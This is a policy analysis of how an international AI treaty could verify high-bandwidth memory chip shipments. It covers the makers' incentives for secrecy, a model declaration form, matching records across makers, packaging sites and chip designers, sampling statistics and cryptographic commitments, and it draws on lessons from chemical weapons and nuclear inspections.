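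The shortage has also given the makers a political reason to avoid disclosure. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the makers have favoured HBM over the ordinary memory that phones, laptops and cars need. Consumer electronics groups have asked the US government to ensure that their industry gets a share of the existing supply. The makers argue that intervention would distort the market. Detailed records of who receives their memory would give their critics useful evidence.

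Long-term agreements could prolong the secrecy. A five-year contract signed in 2026 may contain confidentiality terms that apply until 2031. Negotiators who expect a treaty could ask the makers now to include an exception for reports to an international inspectorate. Adding this to a new contract would be much easier than reopening dozens of old ones.

The makers' strong position may not last in every market. Prices of NAND flash fell across all product lines in November 2026, and the research firm TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). HBM is still scarce, but Samsung and SK Hynix also sell a lot of NAND, so they may have to worry more about keeping their NAND customers.

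### Washington's new leverage

The US government can now ask Samsung and SK Hynix for concessions every year, because they need annual licences to bring American equipment into their Chinese factories. The licences limit quantities, and BIS intends to grant them for equipment that keeps the factories running, but not for equipment to expand or upgrade them (*Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025). In early November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating its licences for 2027 (Nam, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, 2026).

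SK Hynix might be willing to trade HBM records for longer licences, but its recent experience suggests that even a very large offer may not be enough. Its US storage subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in New York. In exchange, it wanted permission to equip unused space at SK Hynix's factory in Dalian, China. Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times after late August, according to 凤凰网's *美国对华限制反伤450亿美元本土投资，SK海力士纽约建厂计划遇阻* (2026). SK Hynix also needed a waiver of the Treasury's limits on investment in China, and the Treasury was waiting to see what Commerce would do.

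By 4 December, Solidigm had dropped the New York plan and still had no licences for the extra equipment. One of Reuters' sources said the weaker NAND market had also contributed to the decision. SK Hynix could reasonably doubt that sharing customer records would secure the licences when $45 billion had not. If the US government wanted records in exchange for licences, it would probably have to commit to the licences in writing.

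#### Tariffs and investment talks

President Trump has also threatened tariffs on companies that do not manufacture in the United States. In early December he mentioned rates of up to 300%, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). SK Hynix is building a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana, but mass production is not due to start until the second half of 2029.

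Tariffs are a fairly weak threat against HBM, because most stacks go to Taiwan for packaging. A US tariff would affect those stacks only if it covered the finished chips or servers, and American cloud companies would probably pay much of it. Tariffs are a stronger threat against the makers' other products, such as memory for PCs.

Washington has separate leverage over the South Korean government. In November, the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 15% on Korean goods, which could rise to 25%. Chips would be exempt because they already fall under other tariffs (정, 2026, *美, 과잉생산 관세...한국 15% 상한 유지 25% 인상 가능성 열어둬*), so the pressure would fall on Korea's other exporters. To protect them, Seoul might offer access to memory makers' records even if Samsung and SK Hynix objected.

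The same trade case gives the companies another reason to be cautious. The US government supported its claim that Korea has too much manufacturing capacity by pointing out that two Korean companies sell more than 70% of the world's DRAM. The companies might expect the government to use more detailed sales records in the same way.

### What could persuade the companies to report?

A legal duty on all three makers to report their customers would remove much of the commercial risk. If only SK Hynix reported, Nvidia might give more of its future orders to Samsung, but it would gain nothing by switching if all three had to report. The duty would also have to cover the Chinese maker CXMT, or some buyers would have a reason to choose it as its HBM improved.

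In 2021, no rule required companies to disclose the same data, and they followed the most cautious of their peers. The Korean firms looked at what TSMC and others had submitted before deciding what to include, and TSMC had left out its customers. A compulsory form with the same fields for every company would prevent this.

The makers would also want protection from lawsuits by their customers. A law could bar suits over any disclosure that the treaty required. The Defense Production Act already shields companies from damages when they comply with an order under it, so Samsung might have been safer in a US court if Raimondo had carried out her threat to use the Act. But Samsung's customers could sue in other countries, so other treaty members would need similar laws.

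An exemption from competition law would have a precedent. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 gives oil companies a defence against US antitrust claims when they share information with the International Energy Agency under an approved agreement. An HBM law could give memory makers a similar defence when they report to inspectors, while leaving it illegal for Samsung to show its figures to Micron.

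A memory maker might leave out past shipments that broke export rules because it fears a fine. A treaty could offer a short amnesty for errors that companies disclosed in their first declaration. Leniency gave Micron a strong incentive to cooperate in the DRAM investigation, which shows that this approach can work. But an amnesty that covered deliberate smuggling would reward the worst offenders, and the US Congress would be unlikely to accept it.

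#### Lost sales and false reports

The makers could still lose some business by reporting. A start-up with a secret chip design might delay an order, and a Chinese company that feared sanctions might look for another supplier. These losses would probably be small while HBM is scarce, because another customer would take the memory. They would matter more if supply caught up with demand.

Misreporting is a greater danger for the treaty. Companies under pressure may appear to comply while supplying little of use, as SK Hynix did in 2021 when it grouped its inventory by industry. They might also sell through a distributor so that the final customer's name never enters their records. Fines would help only if inspectors could detect false reports.

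Memory makers would have less reason to mislead inspectors if governments could not use the records for anything except monitoring the treaty. The treaty could prohibit members from using HBM declarations in tariff cases, tax audits or price investigations. Export controls would be harder to exclude. If an inspector found evidence that a distributor had smuggled 50,000 stacks to a blacklisted company, US officials would want to act on it, and the Senate might never approve a treaty that prevented them from doing so.

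### What Nvidia and the three governments want

Nvidia has the most to lose from a leak, because it buys more HBM than anyone else and its competitors want to see its plans. It would probably resist any system that let a memory maker disclose Nvidia's orders without telling it. But it has some reason to want a reliable count, because officials in Washington are paying close attention to how American technology reaches China, and a verified record of where its memory went could help it answer accusations of diversion. Nvidia might accept inspections more readily if it reported its own purchases and the memory makers only confirmed them.

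Washington wants to know where chips go, as Raimondo said in 2021, and would like Samsung's and SK Hynix's records for its own export controls. It might prefer a private deal with Seoul to a treaty, because a treaty would also give an international body access to Micron's and Nvidia's records. A private deal would do little to limit AI development worldwide, since China would have no reason to accept the results.

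South Korea's government wants to protect the country's two largest chipmakers without angering either Washington or Beijing. *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee, 2026) reports that it is trying to hold US tariffs to 15% while keeping its industrial policies. A request for customer data from an international inspectorate could suit it better than one from Washington alone. Samsung could tell its Chinese customers that it was reporting to a body that China had joined, under rules that applied equally to American companies.

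Beijing has an interest in keeping South Korea's chipmakers at some distance from the United States. In November 2026, the state-run Global Times urged them to resist US pressure, arguing that Washington was putting its own geopolitical aims ahead of their commercial interests (Lee, 2026, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*). China would probably object to any system that sent the names of Chinese buyers to BIS. But it would also like to know how many AI chips American companies are building, and HBM records could help it find out.

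### Why would Beijing trust American and Korean records?

China would have good reasons to doubt the records. Micron is American, and Samsung and SK Hynix are based in South Korea, which relies on the United States for its defence. All three depend on American equipment, so Washington could pressure them to leave memory for a secret US government project out of their records. Chinese officials could compare the makers' records with the books of Chinese buyers, but that would only confirm sales to China, and they would be much more worried about undeclared sales to the United States.

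Competition between the three makers offers limited reassurance. SK Hynix might notice if Samsung supplied Nvidia with far more memory than it had declared, and would have a commercial reason to complain. But the DRAM makers colluded for years while they were competitors, and a government could order all three to stay silent.

Financial reporting makes lying harder. SK Hynix has sold shares in New York since July 2026, so if it hid a large HBM sale from inspectors, it would also have to hide the revenue from its auditors or disguise it. That would risk prosecution for securities fraud. But the prosecutors would be American or Korean, and Beijing might expect them to overlook a false entry that their own governments had requested.

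China has its own ways to punish a company that lied. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and Samsung has a large NAND factory in Xi'an. If Beijing found that either had falsified its declarations, it could restrict that company's factories or sales in China. It has less leverage over Micron, which has already lost some of its Chinese business.

These penalties would deter false reports only if China had a fair chance of detecting them. China would probably insist on helping to choose the inspectors, who would need to see original delivery notes and count stacks at packaging sites. It would have to accept the same inspections at CXMT and Huawei, because the United States would have just as much reason to doubt Chinese records. Each side might accept inspections at home in exchange for inspections of the other's supply chain, although the packaging sites in Taiwan would be especially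 hard to agree on.

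## How could an inspector check the records without exposing customers?

An inspector could do most of the checking without learning any customer's name. Memory makers would file their deliveries under code numbers, packaging sites and chip designers would file matching figures, and inspectors would look for differences. They would read full records only for a random sample of deliveries and for figures that did not match, and only on the company's premises. This would probably catch a single company that filed false figures, but it would work much less well if several companies coordinated their false figures or if nobody recorded a sale.

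### A model declaration

No published proposal contains a form for memory makers to fill in, so the one below is an illustration. It uses the example of a delivery of 30,000 stacks, part of the 120,000 that SK Hynix sends to TSMC for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

| Field | Example | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery number | 4417 | Inspectorate |
| Part number and capacity | HBM4, 36 gigabytes | Inspectorate |
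| Number of stacks | 30,000 | Inspectorate |
| Lot numbers | Attached list | Inspectorate |
| Date and packaging site | 3 March, TSMC in Taiwan | Inspectorate |
| Customer code | C-07 | Inspectorate |
| Stacks returned or replaced | 250 | Inspectorate |
| Customer's name and purchase order | Nvidia | Inspectors, on SK Hynix's premises |
| Rejected stacks | Counted at the factory | Inspectors, on SK Hynix's premises |
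| Prices, forecasts and contract terms | Not filed | SK Hynix only |
| Process settings | Not filed | SK Hynix only |

Inspectors would want to count rejected stacks to find undeclared production. But if SK Hynix filed the number of rejects alongside its output, anyone with the file could work out its yield, which Korean officials might treat as protected technology. Counting the rejects at the factory would avoid the problem.

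SK Hynix would report its deliveries every week. Each quarter it would also report its opening stock, the stacks it had finished and its closing stock, and once a year a director would sign a full statement for audit. Deliveries need weekly reports because an inspector with only quarterly ones would have learned of the December 2024 rush two months after it ended. Most of the information is probably on the delivery notes already.

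Reporting under the chemical weapons treaty is much slower. Governments declare each year's activities by 31 March of the following year, according to the OPCW (2026), which runs the treaty's inspections. A government might therefore not report a transfer from January 2025 until 14 months later. In that time, a packaging site could have built a delivery of HBM into chips and shipped them to a data centre.

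Governments must also declare some planned chemical activities at least 60 days before the year begins (OPCW, 2025). Memory makers could similarly declare the planned output of each factory, which would help inspectors schedule visits. They should leave out planned deliveries to each customer, because those would reveal how many chips Nvidia intended to build.

#### Who would receive it

SK Hynix would send the same file to the Korean government and the international inspectorate at the same time, so that Korean officials could not change it without the inspectorate noticing. Other governments would receive only the inspectorate's conclusions.

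The chemical treaty is a poor model for protecting customer records. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organisation to routinely give member governments one another's declarations. The same rule for HBM would give Micron's delivery figures to Beijing and those of the Chinese maker CXMT to Washington.

The United States and China might still demand the files. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues supports independent efforts by both countries to check compliance. As a compromise, each government could nominate some of the inspectors. Chinese inspectors could then read Micron's records in Idaho without sending a copy to Beijing, and American inspectors could do the same at CXMT.

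### Three levels of access

An inspectorate could ask for national totals, for accounts that identify each customer by a code, or for the full records. The table compares these options.

| | National totals | Coded customer accounts | Full records on company premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors see | Stacks shipped from each country | Every delivery, with a code for the customer | Names, purchase orders, delivery notes and returns |
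| What they could find | A large gap between memory and chips | A gap at one packaging site or in one customer's account | Forged documents and suspicious buyers |
| What a leak could reveal | A rival's output, by subtraction | The size of large customers' orders | Anything an inspector remembered or copied |

National totals are the easiest to obtain but would be of little use alone. If Korea's makers shipped 100,000 more stacks than packaging sites and chip designers could explain, an inspector would not know which of dozens of accounts to examine.

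Memory makers could replace customer names with codes, but a reader of the file could still guess which account was Nvidia's, because Nvidia buys far more HBM than anyone else. To make this harder, SK Hynix could give each large customer several codes and change them every quarter. It would keep the list matching codes to customers on its premises, where an inspector could use it to add up each customer's total purchases.

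The codes would hide small customers much better than large ones, and inspectors have most reason to worry about small, unfamiliar buyers. Inspectors should therefore be able to ask for the name behind any new code or any account that does not balance.

#### Reading the full records

The chemical treaty's inspectors already have a procedure for customer lists. The confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2017) gives a "detailed list of customers, and individual quantities sold to them" as an example of highly protected information, the highest of its three levels. The company may keep such a list at its plant and show it to inspectors only during their visit.

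An HBM inspector could work the same way. SK Hynix would provide a room with the original purchase orders and delivery notes for, say, 300 deliveries. The inspector would compare them with the declaration and leave with only a list of delivery numbers marked "agrees" or "does not agree", so Nvidia's name would never enter the inspectorate's files.

Inspectors could still remember what they had read. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. A government must get at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee gets access to confidential information about activities on its territory. OPCW inspectors may not record unrelated information that they come across by accident.

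Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable if a staff member leaks a secret, although it can discipline the person and, in a serious case, waive their immunity from prosecution. A memory maker would probably want more protection than that, because a leak of Nvidia's order book could cost SK Hynix far more than any former inspector could pay. An HBM treaty would need a compensation fund, or national laws like the American one that lets chemical companies sue their own government.

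The companies could also abuse confidentiality. The OPCW's policy forbids a government from labelling information confidential to hide a violation, but an inspector who could not see a document would have trouble proving that it was withheld for that reason. The treaty should therefore list the documents that companies must always show, beginning with delivery notes.

### Matching three sets of books

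The memory maker, the packaging site and the chip designer each record part of the same process, so their figures should agree. Suppose SK Hynix ships all 120,000 stacks in one quarter and the three companies file these figures:

| Company | Declaration | Stacks |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Shipped to TSMC | 120,000 |
| TSMC | Received from SK Hynix | 120,000 |
| TSMC | Still in stock | 8,000 |
| TSMC | In 560 failed packages | 4,480 |
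| Nvidia | In 13,440 working chips | 107,520 |

The last three rows add up to 120,000, so the account balances. The inspectorate's software could compare SK Hynix's shipments with TSMC's receipts using only the delivery number. It would need the customer code only to include Nvidia's chips in the comparison.

Suppose someone wants to hide another delivery of 10,000 stacks, or some of the chips. Whether the records reveal the deception depends on who takes part in it.

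| False entry | How the books would show it |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix leaves out the delivery | TSMC's receipts are 10,000 stacks higher than SK Hynix's shipments |
| TSMC leaves out the delivery | SK Hynix's shipments are 10,000 stacks higher than TSMC's receipts |
| Nvidia leaves out 1,000 chips | TSMC's final test log lists 1,000 more chips |
| SK Hynix and TSMC leave out the delivery, but Nvidia declares the chips | The chips contain more memory than TSMC received |
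| TSMC and Nvidia leave out 1,000 chips | 8,000 stacks are unexplained |
| TSMC and Nvidia report working chips as failed | The books balance |
| All three leave out the delivery and the chips made with it | The books balance |

Inspectors could catch working chips disguised as scrap by counting and testing the failed packages. But if all three companies leave the same delivery of stacks out of their records, comparing those records won't reveal it.

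Three companies in different countries would find it hard to keep such a secret for long, unless their governments helped. But sometimes fewer than three companies would be involved. Samsung both makes HBM and packages chips, so it would need only the chip designer's cooperation. Huawei could eventually design the chips, make the HBM and package them together by itself.

Inspectors would need evidence from people outside the arrangement, such as freight companies and customs offices. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests checking customs data for a sudden surge in imports that declared facilities could not explain. It also warns that buyers could use shell companies to hide purchases from financial investigators.

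Employees are another source of information. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including those about chip production. A government might stop its workers from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews that do not depend on employees coming forward. An inspector could ask warehouse staff how many lorries left on a particular day, then check the answer against the week's declaration.

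### How many records to check

Matching compares what companies have filed. Inspectors would also need to check the filings against the original documents. The makers may have tens of thousands of delivery notes, and reading every one would expose more customer data than necessary, so inspectors could read a random sample instead.

If a fraction *p* of the entries are false, one random check has a 1 − *p* chance of missing them. The chance that *n* checks all miss them is about (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

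> chance of finding at least one false entry ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of entries are false and an inspector checks 300, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. That chance falls quickly when false entries are rarer.

| Share of entries that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
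| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 14% |

The size of the file hardly affects how large a sample the inspector needs, unless the file is small. A sample of 300 delivery notes works about as well for a file of 50,000 as for one of 10,000.

A clever cheat would put all the false information in a single large delivery note. If a maker had 10,000 notes, 300 checks would have only a 3% chance of including that one. Inspectors could counter this by choosing stacks at random and checking the delivery note for each. A note for 50,000 stacks would be 50 times as likely to be chosen as a note for 1,000, and *p* would become the share of stacks with a false record, however few notes covered them.

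Even so, a sample can miss a lot of memory. In the earlier example, with 8.4 million stacks, a clean sample of 300 would be good evidence that fewer than 1% had false records. But 1% would still be enough memory for about 10,000 AI chips. To detect the 0.2% gap in that example with the same confidence, inspectors would need about 1,500 checks.

The formula also assumes that an inspector always recognises a false entry. If forgeries fooled inspectors half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of exposing a 1% error rate, down from 95%. So it would help to check each delivery against a document from someone else, such as the packaging site's signed receipt.

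#### Counting the stock

Inspectors would also have to check the memory itself against the stock list, in both directions. They could pick entries from the list and ask to see the stacks, which would expose stock that existed only on paper. They could then pick containers from the shelves and look for them on the list, which would expose stacks that the company had not recorded.

A company with several warehouses could move the same stacks from one to the next before each count. To prevent this, inspectors could count all the warehouses on the same day or seal each one after counting it. They should also test a few stacks, because a dummy would be hard to recognise by eye.

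Inspectors need to check that goods on the shelf appear in the records, because sampling the records cannot find a sale that was never entered. Suppose Samsung shipped 50,000 stacks with no delivery note. An inspector could read every note Samsung had and find nothing wrong. Detecting the shipment would take evidence from outside the sales records, such as camera footage from the loading dock, a shortage of finished stacks compared with the wafers that went into production, or a packaging site's declaration that it had received the stacks.

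### Locking in the figures

A dishonest company might alter its records after learning which deliveries an inspector had chosen. Cryptographic commitments would prevent this. A commitment is like a sealed envelope with a number inside. The company hands it over before the inspector picks the sample and cannot change the number later. Some commitments also let an inspector check a total without opening most of the envelopes.

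The example below uses a method that cryptographers call a Pedersen commitment, with numbers small enough to check by hand. SK Hynix has three deliveries to three customers, of 30,000, 20,000 and 40,000 stacks. It counts them in units of 10,000 and chooses a secret random number for each. The rule is:

> commitment = the remainder when 2^quantity × 3^secret is divided by 23

| Delivery | Quantity | Secret number | Calculation | Commitment |
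|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 2^3 × 3^5 = 1,944 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2^2 × 3^3 = 108 | 16 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2^4 × 3^2 = 144 | 6 |

1. **Lock.** SK Hynix sends the inspector the three commitments, 12, 16 and 6. It keeps the quantities and secret numbers to itself.
2. **Declare the total.** SK Hynix states that it shipped 9 units, or 90,000 stacks, and that its secret numbers add up to 10.
3. **Check the total.** The inspector multiplies the commitments, 12 × 16 × 6 = 1,152, and divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 2. The inspector then works out 2^9 × 3^10 = 30,233,088, which also leaves 2. The declared total therefore agrees with the three locked entries, although the inspector has not seen any of them.
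4. **Open a sample.** The inspector picks delivery B. SK Hynix reveals its quantity, 2, and its secret number, 3. The inspector confirms that they produce 16, then compares the 20,000 stacks with the delivery note. Deliveries A and C stay secret.

The method works because multiplying the commitments adds the quantities together and, separately, the secret numbers. To someone who doesn't know the secret number, 16 could stand for any quantity. For example, a quantity of 1 with a secret number of 10 also gives 16.

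That is also a weakness, because SK Hynix could use the second pair to claim that delivery B contained only 10,000 stacks. A real system would use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent method, so that finding a second pair would take an impractical amount of computing. A large enough quantum computer could still find one, so a treaty meant to last for decades would need a way to replace the method.

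A company could also lower its total by committing to a delivery of minus 10,000 stacks. To rule this out, it would have to supply a range proof, which shows mathematically that a hidden quantity is not negative.

#### Matching hidden figures

The same technique could show that a shipment matches a receipt without revealing the quantity. TSMC records delivery B as 2 units and chooses its own secret number, 7. Its commitment is 8, because 2^2 × 3^7 = 8,748, which leaves a remainder of 8. SK Hynix and TSMC then tell the inspector only that their secret numbers differ by 4. The inspector multiplies SK Hynix's 16 by 3^4 and gets 1,296, which also leaves a remainder of 8, so the two companies must have recorded the same quantity.

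This would be most useful if governments refused to let the inspectorate hold delivery figures. If governments trusted the inspectorate with coded accounts, the companies could use a simpler commitment that prevents later changes to the whole file but doesn't support arithmetic.

In either case, the mathematics proves that the figures are consistent, but they could still be false. If SK Hynix and TSMC both locked in 20,000 stacks when SK Hynix had shipped 30,000, the figures would match. They would also match if SK Hynix left out a fourth delivery. Inspectors would still have to open some of the entries and count stacks.

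#### Shared ledgers

Researchers have built prototypes that could handle the record-keeping. Since September 2021, the Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, has worked with the OPCW on MATCH, a project to track chemical transfers on a distributed ledger. Each participant keeps a copy of the same records, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. *MATCH 2.0 Enters Demonstration and Live Testing Phase* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues) describes an updated version that matches the records of companies and governments while keeping their data confidential.

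A prototype ledger for uranium is closer to counting stacks because it tracks individual objects. Researchers at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories simulated 75,000 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the form in which enrichment plants process uranium, at 11 imaginary facilities. Their ledger could easily handle about 150,000 shipments a year. HBM makers ship millions of stacks, but a ledger would probably need fewer entries if it tracked deliveries instead of single stacks. The simulation tested whether the software could handle the number of shipments, but it did not test whether companies' records were truthful.

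### What chemical inspectors have found

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the chemicals it controls into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often produces Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is more like a Schedule 3 chemical, since companies sell a lot of it to ordinary customers.

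Each year, governments declare how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they exported to and imported from every other country, and the OPCW compares the exporter's figure with the importer's. In the declarations for 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting thresholds (70%) did not match, according to the OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The rate for 2019 was 71%, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

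If 70% of HBM accounts failed to match, inspectors could not pick out the dishonest ones. But the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes mostly innocent causes of discrepancies, and some of them could not affect HBM.

| Cause of a chemical mismatch | Could it happen with HBM? |
|---|---|
| One country reports litres and the other kilograms | No, because both would count stacks |
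| One country weighs a whole mixture and the other only the controlled chemical | No |
| "1,500 tonnes" means 1.5 tonnes in some countries and 1,500 in others | Yes, but software could catch it |
| An exporter ships in December and the importer receives in January | Yes, but delivery numbers and dates would explain it |
| The exporter names a country that the goods only passed through | Yes, especially if it used the billing address |
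| Goods pass through a free port without the government's knowledge | Yes, through distributors' warehouses |
| A company leaves out sales below a minimum size | Only if the treaty set a minimum |

A minimum size for reported sales can make two countries' totals disagree, because the unreported sales add up. In one of the guidance's examples, the exporting country asks each company to report only sales above 1 tonne. It declares a total of 1.2 tonnes, while the importing country declares 2.6 tonnes. If the two declarations differ by less than a threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals, the OPCW ignores the difference. An HBM treaty should have no reporting minimum, because a smuggler could otherwise split a large order into sales too small to report.

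Governments did much better with Schedule 1 chemicals. Both sides reported 28 of the 29 transfers in the 2023 declarations. Governments notify the OPCW of each of these transfers individually, as well as declaring them each year. The comparison is not entirely fair, because there are very few transfers and officials presumably watch nerve agents more closely than industrial chemicals. But the better match is still a good reason for HBM makers to report each delivery separately instead of filing a yearly total.

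#### Settling a mismatch

When two declarations disagree, the OPCW writes to both governments, and each replies with a form that lists the possible causes. Under the guidance, officials should protect trade secrets in ordinary emails by identifying the case with a code and not naming the other country. HBM inspectors could use delivery numbers in the same way.

The form also lets a government answer that it has checked its figures and found no error. If both governments reply that way, the discrepancy remains, which may help explain why the mismatch rate has hardly changed in years. An HBM treaty would need a firmer rule. It might give companies 30 days to explain a difference, after which inspectors could read both companies' full records.

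#### Late filings and site visits

Many governments also file late. Of the 102 that submitted declarations of past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline. In 2026, 72 met it, including 6 that had nothing to declare. Fewer countries would have to file HBM declarations, but a weekly report would be almost useless if it arrived three months late.

The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, when 5,072 sites were open to inspection. It visited 18% of the Schedule 2 sites but only 3% of the Schedule 3 sites. If a treaty covered 40 memory factories, packaging sites and warehouses, HBM inspectors could visit each one five times a year with the same number of inspections.

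Inspectors checking these records would probably find many mistakes and few clear violations. In 108 of the 200 chemical inspections, the OPCW's inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention. Three turned out to be at plants that were not subject to inspection, because of errors in their declarations.

#### Syria's missing declarations

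A determined government can leave a lot out of a declaration, as Syria did with its chemical weapons. Between 2014 and the end of 2024, OPCW staff raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration and resolved only 7. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites, six types of chemical agent and a substantial quantity of munitions.

The OPCW's staff found these gaps by investigating inconsistencies, not by matching Syria's trade figures with another country's. An undeclared HBM factory that supplied an undeclared packaging site would pose a similar problem. Its stacks wouldn't appear in anyone's accounts, so inspectors would have to find the factory first.

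### What nuclear accounting adds

The IAEA's accounts for nuclear material are closer to a balance of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks. Its *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001) sets out three kinds of report, each with an obvious HBM equivalent.

| Nuclear report | What it covers | HBM equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory change report | Material arriving, leaving or changing form | Weekly deliveries and receipts |
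| Physical inventory listing | Material found in a stocktake | Quarterly stock count |
| Material balance report | Whether the changes explain the difference between two stocktakes | Stack balance |

Any difference that remains is what the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* calls "material unaccounted for". Some is normal at plants that handle uranium as a powder, liquid or gas, because instruments are not exact and a little material sticks to the pipes. Stacks are easier to account for because an inspector can count them one by one. The difference should be exactly zero if everyone reports honestly, keeps good records and saves the scrap.

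Uranium is radioactive, so inspectors can detect it with instruments and find traces of it on surfaces months after someone has moved it. HBM leaves no such trace, and a smuggled stack looks much like any other electronic part. HBM inspectors would therefore depend more on paperwork and cameras.

The IAEA must also protect secrets. Article 5 of the IAEA's inspection agreement with Iran, for example, requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". An HBM inspectorate would have more to protect, because it would also see sales records.

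#### Matching shipments across borders

Nuclear inspectors match shipments with receipts on a large scale. The IAEA receives reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, about 500,000 of them transfers, according to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016). The agency's software could automatically match around 95% of the transfers within a country but only 25% of those between countries. Staff had to work through much of the rest by hand.

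The low figure for foreign transfers is the more worrying one for HBM, because most stacks cross a border on the way from Korea to Taiwan. But poor reporting causes many of the failures, and Gilligan and colleagues recommend several remedies that an HBM treaty could adopt from the start:

- The receiver uses the shipper's batch name and quantity in its first report, then files a correction if its own count differs.
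- All the facilities within a country use a single set of codes to describe their material.
- Software checks each report for errors before the government sends it.
- Each government has one permanent contact address for questions about mismatches.

Under the first rule, TSMC would initially report 30,000 stacks for delivery 4417 even if it had counted only 29,900, and would report the missing 100 separately. The software could then match the delivery at once, and inspectors could concentrate on the shortage. For HBM, TSMC should file its own count on the same day so that nobody forgets the correction.

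Gilligan and colleagues also describe cases that would be hard for any software to match, such as a ship that breaks down and returns to port after the exporter has reported the shipment. They note that some mismatches stay open for months, years or even decades, and that older ones are harder to resolve. Mismatches also arise when one country with nuclear weapons voluntarily reports a transfer and the other side does not. An HBM treaty that exempted military suppliers would create similar gaps.

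#### How much could go missing

Nuclear inspectors aim to detect any loss of at least a "significant quantity" of material, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. The US think tank FDD (2017) explains that matching transfer reports is one of the activities that together give the IAEA high confidence that nobody has diverted that much.

An equivalent target for HBM would be hard to meet if negotiators based it on computing power. By Nvidia's preliminary FP8 figures, two Rubin chips, which together contain only 16 stacks, would exceed the 16-H100 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. No audit could reliably find 16 missing stacks among millions. Negotiators would have to set a much larger target for the memory accounts, perhaps in the thousands of stacks, and use other methods to look for small clusters.

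#### Declared and undeclared material

The IAEA distinguishes between confirming what a country has declared and ruling out undeclared nuclear material. It says it carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. Of the 137 countries with both a full inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol, it concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had undeclared material.

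After a year of matching and sampling, an HBM inspectorate might be able to report that all of Samsung's declared stacks had gone into declared chips. It would also have to check the factory's wafers and equipment before it could report that Samsung had made no other stacks.

An inspector would also lose confidence quickly if a country stopped cooperating. After the military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran stopped sending accounting reports on its nuclear facilities, and inspectors lost access to nearly all of them. The IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it could not check Iran's declared material, the less assurance it could give. Inspectors returning to Iran would still be looking for enriched uranium. But a packaging site can turn a delivery of HBM into finished chips in about two months, so after a longer gap inspectors would have to look for the memory inside AI chips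 that might already have left the country.
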